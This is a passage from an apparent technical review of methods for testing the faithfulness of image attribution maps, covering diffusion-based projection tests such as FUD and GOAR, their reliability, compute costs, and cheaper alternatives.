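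In another measurement, Zhu and colleagues masked 10% of the pixels and tracked the distance between the generated image and the original. The distance fell from about 80 to below 5 over 100 denoising steps. They present this as confirmation that the process introduces no additional distortion. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the starting distance suggests, a final distance of 5 means the typical error in the masked area is below 4% of the brightness range. So the diffusion model had largely restored the masked pixels, as it did when half the image was missing.

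In this case the masked pixels were the ones the map ranked lowest, and many were probably plain background, which is easy to predict and harmless to restore. The same similarity would matter much more if the pixels belonged to the object. Researchers should therefore report similarity inside the masked region separately.

### Smoother curves

As a test removes more of an image, the classifier's confidence may jump up and down. Zhu and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares the confidence at every pair of steps. A value of 1 means confidence falls at every step, and 0 means it rises in as many pairs as it falls.

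For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, τ rose from 0.22 under insertion and deletion to 0.69 under FUD. Confidence was therefore lower at the later step in about 61% of step pairs under insertion and deletion and 85% under FUD. On ViT-B/16, τ rose from 0.46 to 0.78. It also rose for all ten other attribution methods on both classifiers.

The low value under the older test doesn't necessarily mean the test was unreliable. Integrated Gradients had an area under the deletion curve of 0.053, the second lowest of the eleven methods (lower is better). The model's confidence probably fell sharply after the first few removals and then stayed near zero. Kendall's τ ignores the size of a change, so tiny fluctuations near zero count as much as the initial drop.

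An accurate confidence curve can also rise. Suppose a photograph contains a cat and a dog, and the test tracks the classifier's confidence in "cat". Removing part of the dog may raise that confidence because the dog was evidence for another class. If it does, a steadily falling curve would misrepresent the classifier's behavior.

FUD's classifier term could also make the curves smooth, because it acts on more generated pixels as the test keeps fewer original ones. Confidence would then tend to fall steadily for any map, even a random one. Running FUD on random maps, with and without the term, would show how much of the smoothness comes from the test itself.

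### Why a new ranking does not show which one is right

FUD ranks attribution methods very differently from the insertion score. ISA (Iterative Search Attribution) had the best insertion score of the eleven methods, 0.568, but the second-lowest FUD score, 0.232. BIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients that uses adversarial examples as baselines, was fifth on insertion and first on FUD. Across all the methods in Zhu and colleagues' table, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.02, so the two rankings are almost unrelated.

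The lack of agreement is striking because both tests keep the highest-ranked pixels and measure the classifier's confidence. They differ in how they fill the remaining pixels, which are black or blurred in one test and generated in the other. Zhu and colleagues conclude that FUD clarifies which methods are more trustworthy, but the same numbers could also mean that FUD introduces a new distortion. The older tests aren't a firm standard for comparison either, since insertion and deletion also have a rank correlation of about −0.05 with each other in this table.

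Two tests can disagree about a map without either being wrong, because some tests measure different properties. Suppose a classifier recognises a cat whenever either the ears or the tail is visible, and a map marks only the ears. Keeping only the ears preserves the prediction, so the map passes a test of whether the marked pixels are sufficient. Removing the ears also preserves the prediction, because the tail remains, so the map fails a test of whether the prediction depends on the marked pixels.

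Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They trace such conflicts to three choices: what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. Calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify these choices. A developer looking for a spurious feature might need to know what the prediction depends on, while someone else needs to test whether the marked evidence is sufficient for the prediction.

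Projection changes the altered inputs and sometimes the claim being tested. GOAR, for example, treats an attribution map as a direction, while deletion treats it as a ranking of pixels. If projection changes the order of explanation methods, the evaluation may therefore be testing a different claim, measuring more accurately or introducing a new error. Shanklin and colleagues exclude ROAR from their framework because it changes the model as well as the input, which GOAR also does.

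The test's stability is easier to establish than its correctness. Researchers can randomly split the images into two halves and check whether the explanation methods rank the same in both. If the rankings differ, the test can't support a conclusion about which method is better. If they match, the test is consistent but may still be wrong. To check its correctness, researchers need cases with a known answer, such as the planted symbols, where they can count how often the test ranks the correct map above a random one.

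### The same output through a different computation

A realistic image with the right prediction can still mislead, because the classifier may have reached that prediction in a different way. Zhang and McMillan (2025) call this "pathway rerouting" in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* and demonstrate it with EQO, a method that directly optimises an attribution map for a high insertion score.

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, EQO scored 0.849 on insertion, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM. To find out whether this high score depended on the features behind the original prediction, they did the following:

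1. Run the classifier on the original image and record its confidence.
2. Switch off channels in the last block of the network one at a time, always choosing the channel that lowers the confidence most, until the confidence has halved. Each channel responds to a particular kind of visual feature.
3. Repeat the insertion test with these channels switched off.
4. Divide the new insertion score by the old one.

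EQO kept 82% of its score, while the established methods in the main comparison kept only 38–46%. Switching off the same number of random channels barely lowered the score for any method, so the drop was not just due to general damage to the network. EQO had found combinations of pixels that produced the right output mostly through other channels.

A second check started from an entirely black image, which contains no evidence for any class. The same optimisation still made the classifier predict the requested class in 93–100% of cases, depending on the convolutional network.

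Projection may make rerouting harder, because rerouting relies on optimised combinations of pixels that are fragile and unnatural. Zhang and McMillan mention that realistic perturbations might limit rerouting, but they tested only black, blurred and plain-coloured replacements. FUD deserves particular attention because it also uses the classifier's gradient to create an image. FUD uses the gradient to lower confidence, so a low score could come from newly activated features rather than missing evidence.

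Researchers can apply the channel check to any projection test that keeps the original classifier. They would switch off the channels behind the original prediction and measure how much of the classifier's confidence on the projected images remains. If most of it remains, the classifier is probably using other channels to make the prediction on those images. The check can't link GOAR's results to the original model's computation, because GOAR trains a new classifier whose channels don't correspond to the original's.

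The check also has weaknesses. Switching off channels puts the network into internal states that did not occur in training, so the off-manifold problem recurs inside the network. There is also no threshold above which a result proves rerouting. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, a similar check that masked image patches didn't separate EQO (45%) from an established method (47%).

Running the test in both directions gave a warning with less effort. EQO had an excellent insertion score, but its deletion score on ImageNet was worse than that of every other method in the main comparison. FUD runs in only one direction, so it lacks this safeguard.

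### Checks to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for attribution studies that covers the model, the baseline, sanity checks and measures of faithfulness and stability. They also warn that a generative model used to produce realistic inputs needs its own validation, and that standard measures of image quality may not be suitable. A study that uses projection should add:

- **Projection on and off:** results for the same maps and images, with separate curves for the attribution methods and the random control.
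- **Useless maps:** random maps that move the image equally far after projection, and maps from a classifier with random weights.
- **A known answer:** a planted feature or an artificial dataset with dependent features. For linear models, use both the weights and the weighted values as ground truth.
- **Realism and removal:** how easily an independent detector recognises the altered images, and how much of the original content returned to the masked region.
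- **Stability:** the ranking on separate halves of the images and with several random seeds, with margins of error.
- **Internal agreement:** for tests that keep the original classifier, the share of the score that survives when the channels behind the original prediction are off.
- **The claim under test:** whether the map is supposed to show a direction, the features that the prediction depends on, or features that are enough to support it.

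## What projection costs and what can replace it

Park and colleagues list heavy computation as one of GOAR's significant limitations, and Zhu and colleagues accept a slower test in exchange for more realistic images. How much projection slows a test depends on what else the test has to do.

The evaluator needs to train the diffusion model only once per dataset, and a public model already exists for ImageNet. Guarding against memorisation by training a separate model on each half of the data requires two training runs. Projection time is proportional to the number of images and denoising steps. GOAR and ROAR, unlike FUD, also require retraining a classifier. The evaluator must repeat the projection and any retraining for every attribution method, perturbation strength and random seed.

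### A budget for GOAR

Park and colleagues report that projecting all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images takes 3 to 4 minutes on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. That is about 3.5 milliseconds per image. On GOAR's 25-step schedule, denoising from timestep 160 takes only five runs of the network, and denoising from timestep 280 takes eight.

Suppose an evaluator tests six attribution methods and a random control at ten strengths. The 70 projections take about four hours. The evaluator must also retrain a ResNet18 classifier 70 times, for up to 200 epochs (passes through the training data) each time. Park and colleagues don't report how long retraining takes, but if an epoch takes 15 seconds, a 200-epoch run takes 50 minutes and all 70 take 58 hours. Projection is then about 7% of the total. Park and colleagues also use early stopping, which ends training once it no longer helps. If every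 run ended after 30 epochs, retraining would take about nine hours and projection would be roughly a third of the total.

ROAR needs the same 70 retrainings if it uses ten removal levels. So on small images, most of GOAR's compute time goes to retraining, and removing the diffusion model would save little of it. With five seeds, projection takes about 20 hours in total and retraining takes between 44 and 292 hours.

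### A budget for FUD

FUD keeps the original classifier, so nearly all its computation goes into generating images. Zhu and colleagues timed it on ViT-B/16, one image at a time. It took 0.40 seconds with 10 denoising steps and 4.04 seconds with 100, the number they used in their experiments.

The evaluation covered 11 attribution methods on two classifiers with 1,000 images, for a total of 22,000 image-attribution pairs. If the ViT timing also holds for ResNet-50, the whole comparison takes about 25 GPU-hours at 100 steps and 2.4 GPU-hours at 10 steps.

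These totals assume that the reported times cover every masking level, as described in the appendix. In the main text, however, the time is a few seconds per image for each level. If the main text is right, the nine levels from 10% to 90% would bring the totals to 222 GPU-hours at 100 steps and 22 GPU-hours at 10 steps.

A timing from another study favours the higher figures. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran an ImageNet diffusion model of the same type and resolution on Nvidia H100 GPUs. They cut a 960 × 540 pixel web page into overlapping tiles (15, judging by the spacing they give) and ran 200 network evaluations on each. This took 45.57 seconds, or about 15 milliseconds per evaluation. If FUD's 4.04 seconds covered nine levels of 100 steps, each evaluation would take 4.5 milliseconds on an L40S, which is slower than the H100. If it covered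 one level, each would take 40 milliseconds, which is much more plausible. A study of this size is therefore likely to need about 220 GPU-hours, and several times that if it averages over several fills.

### How image size changes the balance

FUD takes over a thousand times as long to produce an image as GOAR does. Its images have 64 times as many pixels, its network is larger, and it runs that network 100 times instead of five to eight.

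Projection takes up little of GOAR's running time on CIFAR-10, but it would be the slowest step on ImageNet, which has about 1.33 million training and validation images. At 15 milliseconds per evaluation and six evaluations per image, projecting the dataset once would take 34 hours on an H100, and projecting it 70 times would take almost 2,400 hours. Retraining a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs at an assumed 2,500 images per second would take about 13 hours, or 900 hours for 70 runs.

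Shrinking images before projection saves time but can destroy the evidence that the classifier needs. Lin and colleagues tested purification for an AI agent that reads a shop's web page and picks one of five products. Resizing the page to 256 × 256 pixels cut the time per run from 1.05 to 0.29 seconds, but the agent's accuracy on unattacked pages fell by 16.5 percentage points, compared with 3.0 when the purifier worked on full-resolution tiles. On questions about text in photographs, accuracy fell by 35.7 points with resizing.

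### Using fewer denoising steps

How many steps a projection needs depends on the sampler. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, ran DiffPure on CIFAR-10 from timestep 100 and varied the number of denoising steps:

| Steps | DDIM, clean images | DDIM, attacked images | DDPM, clean images | DDPM, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.50% | 41.21% | 90.49% | 45.83% |
| 10 | 92.18% | 41.02% | 84.77% | 41.02% |
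| 5 | 92.38% | 42.16% | 68.75% | 31.25% |
| 1 | 91.80% | 41.41% | 17.58% | Not reported |

With DDIM, a single step removed the attacks as well as 100 steps did, but lowered the score on clean images by 1.7 points. DDPM became almost useless with a single step. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the fresh randomness that DDPM adds during denoising.

The Gaussian approximation also suggests that extra DDIM steps do little to stop a leak. One step and many steps both rescale the same noisy image, by different amounts in each direction. Rescaling shrinks a leaked pattern and the natural variation around it by the same factor, so a retrained classifier can detect the pattern equally well in both cases. One step does lose realistic detail, because it returns an average of the possible clean images. Only a retrained classifier can adapt to the resulting blur.

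This result doesn't carry over to inpainting. DiffPure starts at timestep 100, where most of the image is still visible, whereas FUD fills masked regions starting from pure noise. A single estimate from pure noise is a featureless blur, so the model needs several steps to produce a clear layout. Zhu and colleagues report the running time for 10 steps but not the image quality or the ranking of attribution methods, so the test may be worse with 10 steps. If 10 steps are enough, an evaluator could generate ten different fills with the computation needed for one 100-step fill, which would reduce the chance of ranking two similar methods in the wrong order.

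Similar savings seem possible when purifying larger images. Lin and colleagues reduced a 200-step purifier to four steps, which cut the time per web page from 45.57 to 1.05 seconds. Both versions lowered the agent's accuracy on clean pages by 3.0 points. On 60 attacked pages, the agent picked the right product 88.3% of the time with the 200-step version and 87.5% with the four-step version.

However, the fast version did not remove smooth changes. For the low-frequency attacks, a median of 91% of the perturbation's energy remained in the product photo after purification. The agent still usually chose correctly, which is direct evidence that a purifier can restore the right decision while leaving most of a smooth pattern in place.

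### One-step purifiers

Other researchers use distillation, which trains a new network to do in one step what a diffusion model does in many. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) introduces OSCP, which purifies an ImageNet photograph in about 0.1 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for DiffPure on the same GPU. A face photograph of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels takes 0.5 seconds. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) reports about 0.2 seconds for its own purifier, 0.8 for OSCP and 53 for DiffPure. The times in the two papers differ by a factor of eight for OSCP and five for DiffPure, so speeds are comparable only within a paper. In both papers, the gain over DiffPure is at least 60-fold.

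Both papers measure defence against attacks, and three features of their purifiers could cause trouble in an explanation test:

- **Edge guidance.** Both purifiers extract the edges of the altered image and use them to steer the output. If the image has a blacked-out rectangle, its outline is among those edges, so the purifier may preserve the shape of the mask. Switching the guidance off is possible. In OSCP's case this lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on clean images and 2.4 on attacked ones.
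- **Training on attacks.** The networks learn to turn attacked images back into the clean originals. An explanation test removes evidence on purpose, and a network with this training may try to restore it.
- **Training images.** OSCP learned from 40,000 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Zhu and colleagues drew their 1,000 test images at random from the same set, so about 800 images in a sample like theirs would be ones that OSCP had already seen.

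GOAR shows that denoising with only a handful of steps can work in an explanation test. Zhu and colleagues leave faster samplers such as DDIM for future work, although their appendix says they already use DDIM. Before adopting a distilled purifier, an evaluator could rank a few attribution methods on a small set of images with both the distilled and the slower version, to check whether the rankings differ.

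### Replacing the diffusion model

Interpolation is the way to fill a hole that takes the least computation. ROAD, which computes each missing pixel from its neighbours, only has to solve a system of linear equations for each image. It hides the shape of the mask fairly well and can't add a new object part, such as a beak or paw. But in a large hole it produces a smooth blur that no photograph would contain, and Park and colleagues point out that it works only for images; a table of credit records, for example, has no neighbouring pixels to average.

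Vision transformers can skip the missing patches instead, which requires no image generation. Blücher and colleagues found that this gives much the same confidence as diffusion fills, but convolutional networks can't skip patches.

Another approach changes the classifier instead of the image. The evaluator fine-tunes the tested model, or trains it a little further, on images with masked regions, so that such images become part of its training data. *F-Fidelity* (2024) reports that fine-tuning greatly reduces the out-of-distribution problem and that the resulting test outperforms earlier ones on several kinds of data. How well fine-tuning works when training data are scarce is still an open question.

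Fine-tuning happens once per classifier, and the same fine-tuned model can score every attribution method. Evaluating the 22,000 pairs in the FUD comparison at nine masking levels each requires 198,000 classifier runs. At 1,000 images per second, that takes just over three minutes, compared with roughly 220 GPU-hours for FUD. Fine-tuning also avoids hallucinated evidence because it generates no new content.

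The drawback is that the fine-tuned model is not the one the attribution maps explain. Fine-tuning can teach a model to rely on background or texture when the object is missing, even if the original model never did. Because the fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, it probably stays closer to the original than a model retrained from scratch, but an evaluator should check how often the fine-tuned and original models agree on unmasked images. The masks used in training also matter, as they do for Eval-X, because training on scattered missing pixels doesn't prepare a model for a large connected hole.

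*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids the mismatch by making the fine-tuned model the one that people use. In its experiments with RoBERTa, a language model, fine-tuning on masked text did not lower performance on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked inputs were now in-distribution. This suits a developer who can still change the model, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model already in use.

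IDSDS, a 2024 test by Hesse and colleagues, also relies on fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues found that a detector recognised IDSDS's altered images more easily than ROAD's. But they judge realism relative to the original classifier, while IDSDS uses a different classifier, fine-tuned on altered images. Their result is therefore a poor measure of how well IDSDS works.

Tasks with known answers, such as finding a planted symbol, need no altered images. Park and colleagues consider such tests precise but usable only in very limited scenarios. An explanation method that finds a planted symbol may still fail on the subtler evidence in ordinary photographs. These tasks are better suited to checking an evaluation method than to replacing it.

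| Route | Extra computation | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | One linear system per image | Makes the mask harder to read; adds no objects | Blurred areas in large holes |
| Skipping patches | None | Needs no fill | Works only for some architectures |
| Fine-tuning on masked images | One training run per classifier | Makes masked images familiar | Tests a changed model |
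| Known answers | One training run per task | Needs no altered images | May not apply to ordinary images |

None of these alternatives works for GOAR, which subtracts the whole attribution map from the image. This changes every pixel, so there is no removed region to fill in or skip. Park and colleagues suggest that future work should remove the bias from the retrained model without using a diffusion model, but they don't propose a method.

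### Testing the generator against a cheap control

Research on Integrated Gradients also raises the question of what a generative model contributes. Integrated Gradients usually follows a straight path from a black baseline, and the images along it can look unnatural. Several recent methods therefore use a diffusion or flow model to create a more realistic, curved path. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that these methods also change the baseline, because they start from noise instead of a black image. An improvement could therefore come from the new path or the new baseline.

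They separated the two by simplifying the method one part at a time, using two generative models, three datasets and two classifiers:

1. Use the generative model's full curved path from noise to the image.
2. Keep the same starting noise but replace the curve with a straight line.
3. Swap the starting noise between images, so that it no longer matches the image.
4. Drop the generator and draw a straight line from ordinary Gaussian noise, limited to the range of valid pixel values.

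The last version uses no generative model, but it did significantly better than the full path in 63 of 96 comparisons and worse in five. Swapping the noise between images also improved the deletion score in all 12 combinations of generator, dataset and classifier. The generative methods seem to have helped mainly by replacing the black baseline with noise. Averaging over 16 noise baselines gave the best overall results but takes 16 times as many gradient computations as using one.

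All five of Kavak and Wachinger's faithfulness measures, including deletion and insertion, fill removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour, so some of this evidence has the weakness that projection is meant to correct. Only their measures of localisation and class sensitivity avoid this. On these, the simple baseline was never significantly worse at placing high scores on the labelled object, and its maps changed more in all 12 settings when the target class changed. The study is about making attribution maps, so it doesn't show that diffusion models are unnecessary for evaluating them. But projection also combines adding noise with denoising, and a similar experiment could separate their effects.

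In a retraining test, the noise may cause most of the drop in accuracy. DDIM's output depends only on the noisy image and the fixed network, so it can't contain any information about the label that the noisy image lacks. In the two-pixel example, where each class has its own shift of 0.1 across the diagonal, adding noise of 0.56 lowers a contrast-based classifier's accuracy from almost 100% to 57%. Denoising afterwards leaves the accuracy at 57%.

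An evaluator could therefore subtract the attribution map, add the noise and retrain the classifier directly on the noisy images. A real diffusion model might still help by removing patterns that this linear example can't capture, or by making the remaining evidence easier for the classifier to learn. Park and colleagues compared GOAR with and without the whole projection, so their results don't show how much the denoising alone adds.

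A slightly stronger control would replace the diffusion model with a linear filter. The evaluator measures the variance V of the training images at each spatial frequency, then multiplies each wave in the noisy image by √(V/(V + s²)). This reproduces the Gaussian approximation of DDIM with about as much compute as a Fourier transform. Unlike raw noise, the output is smooth enough that the evaluator can also try it on an unchanged classifier.

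A pilot on CIFAR-10 could compare three versions: noise alone, the linear filter and the diffusion model. With six attribution methods and a random control, each tested at two strengths, every version would need 14 retrainings. Planting a symbol in the training images would make the correct map known, so the pilot could measure which version most often ranks that map first.
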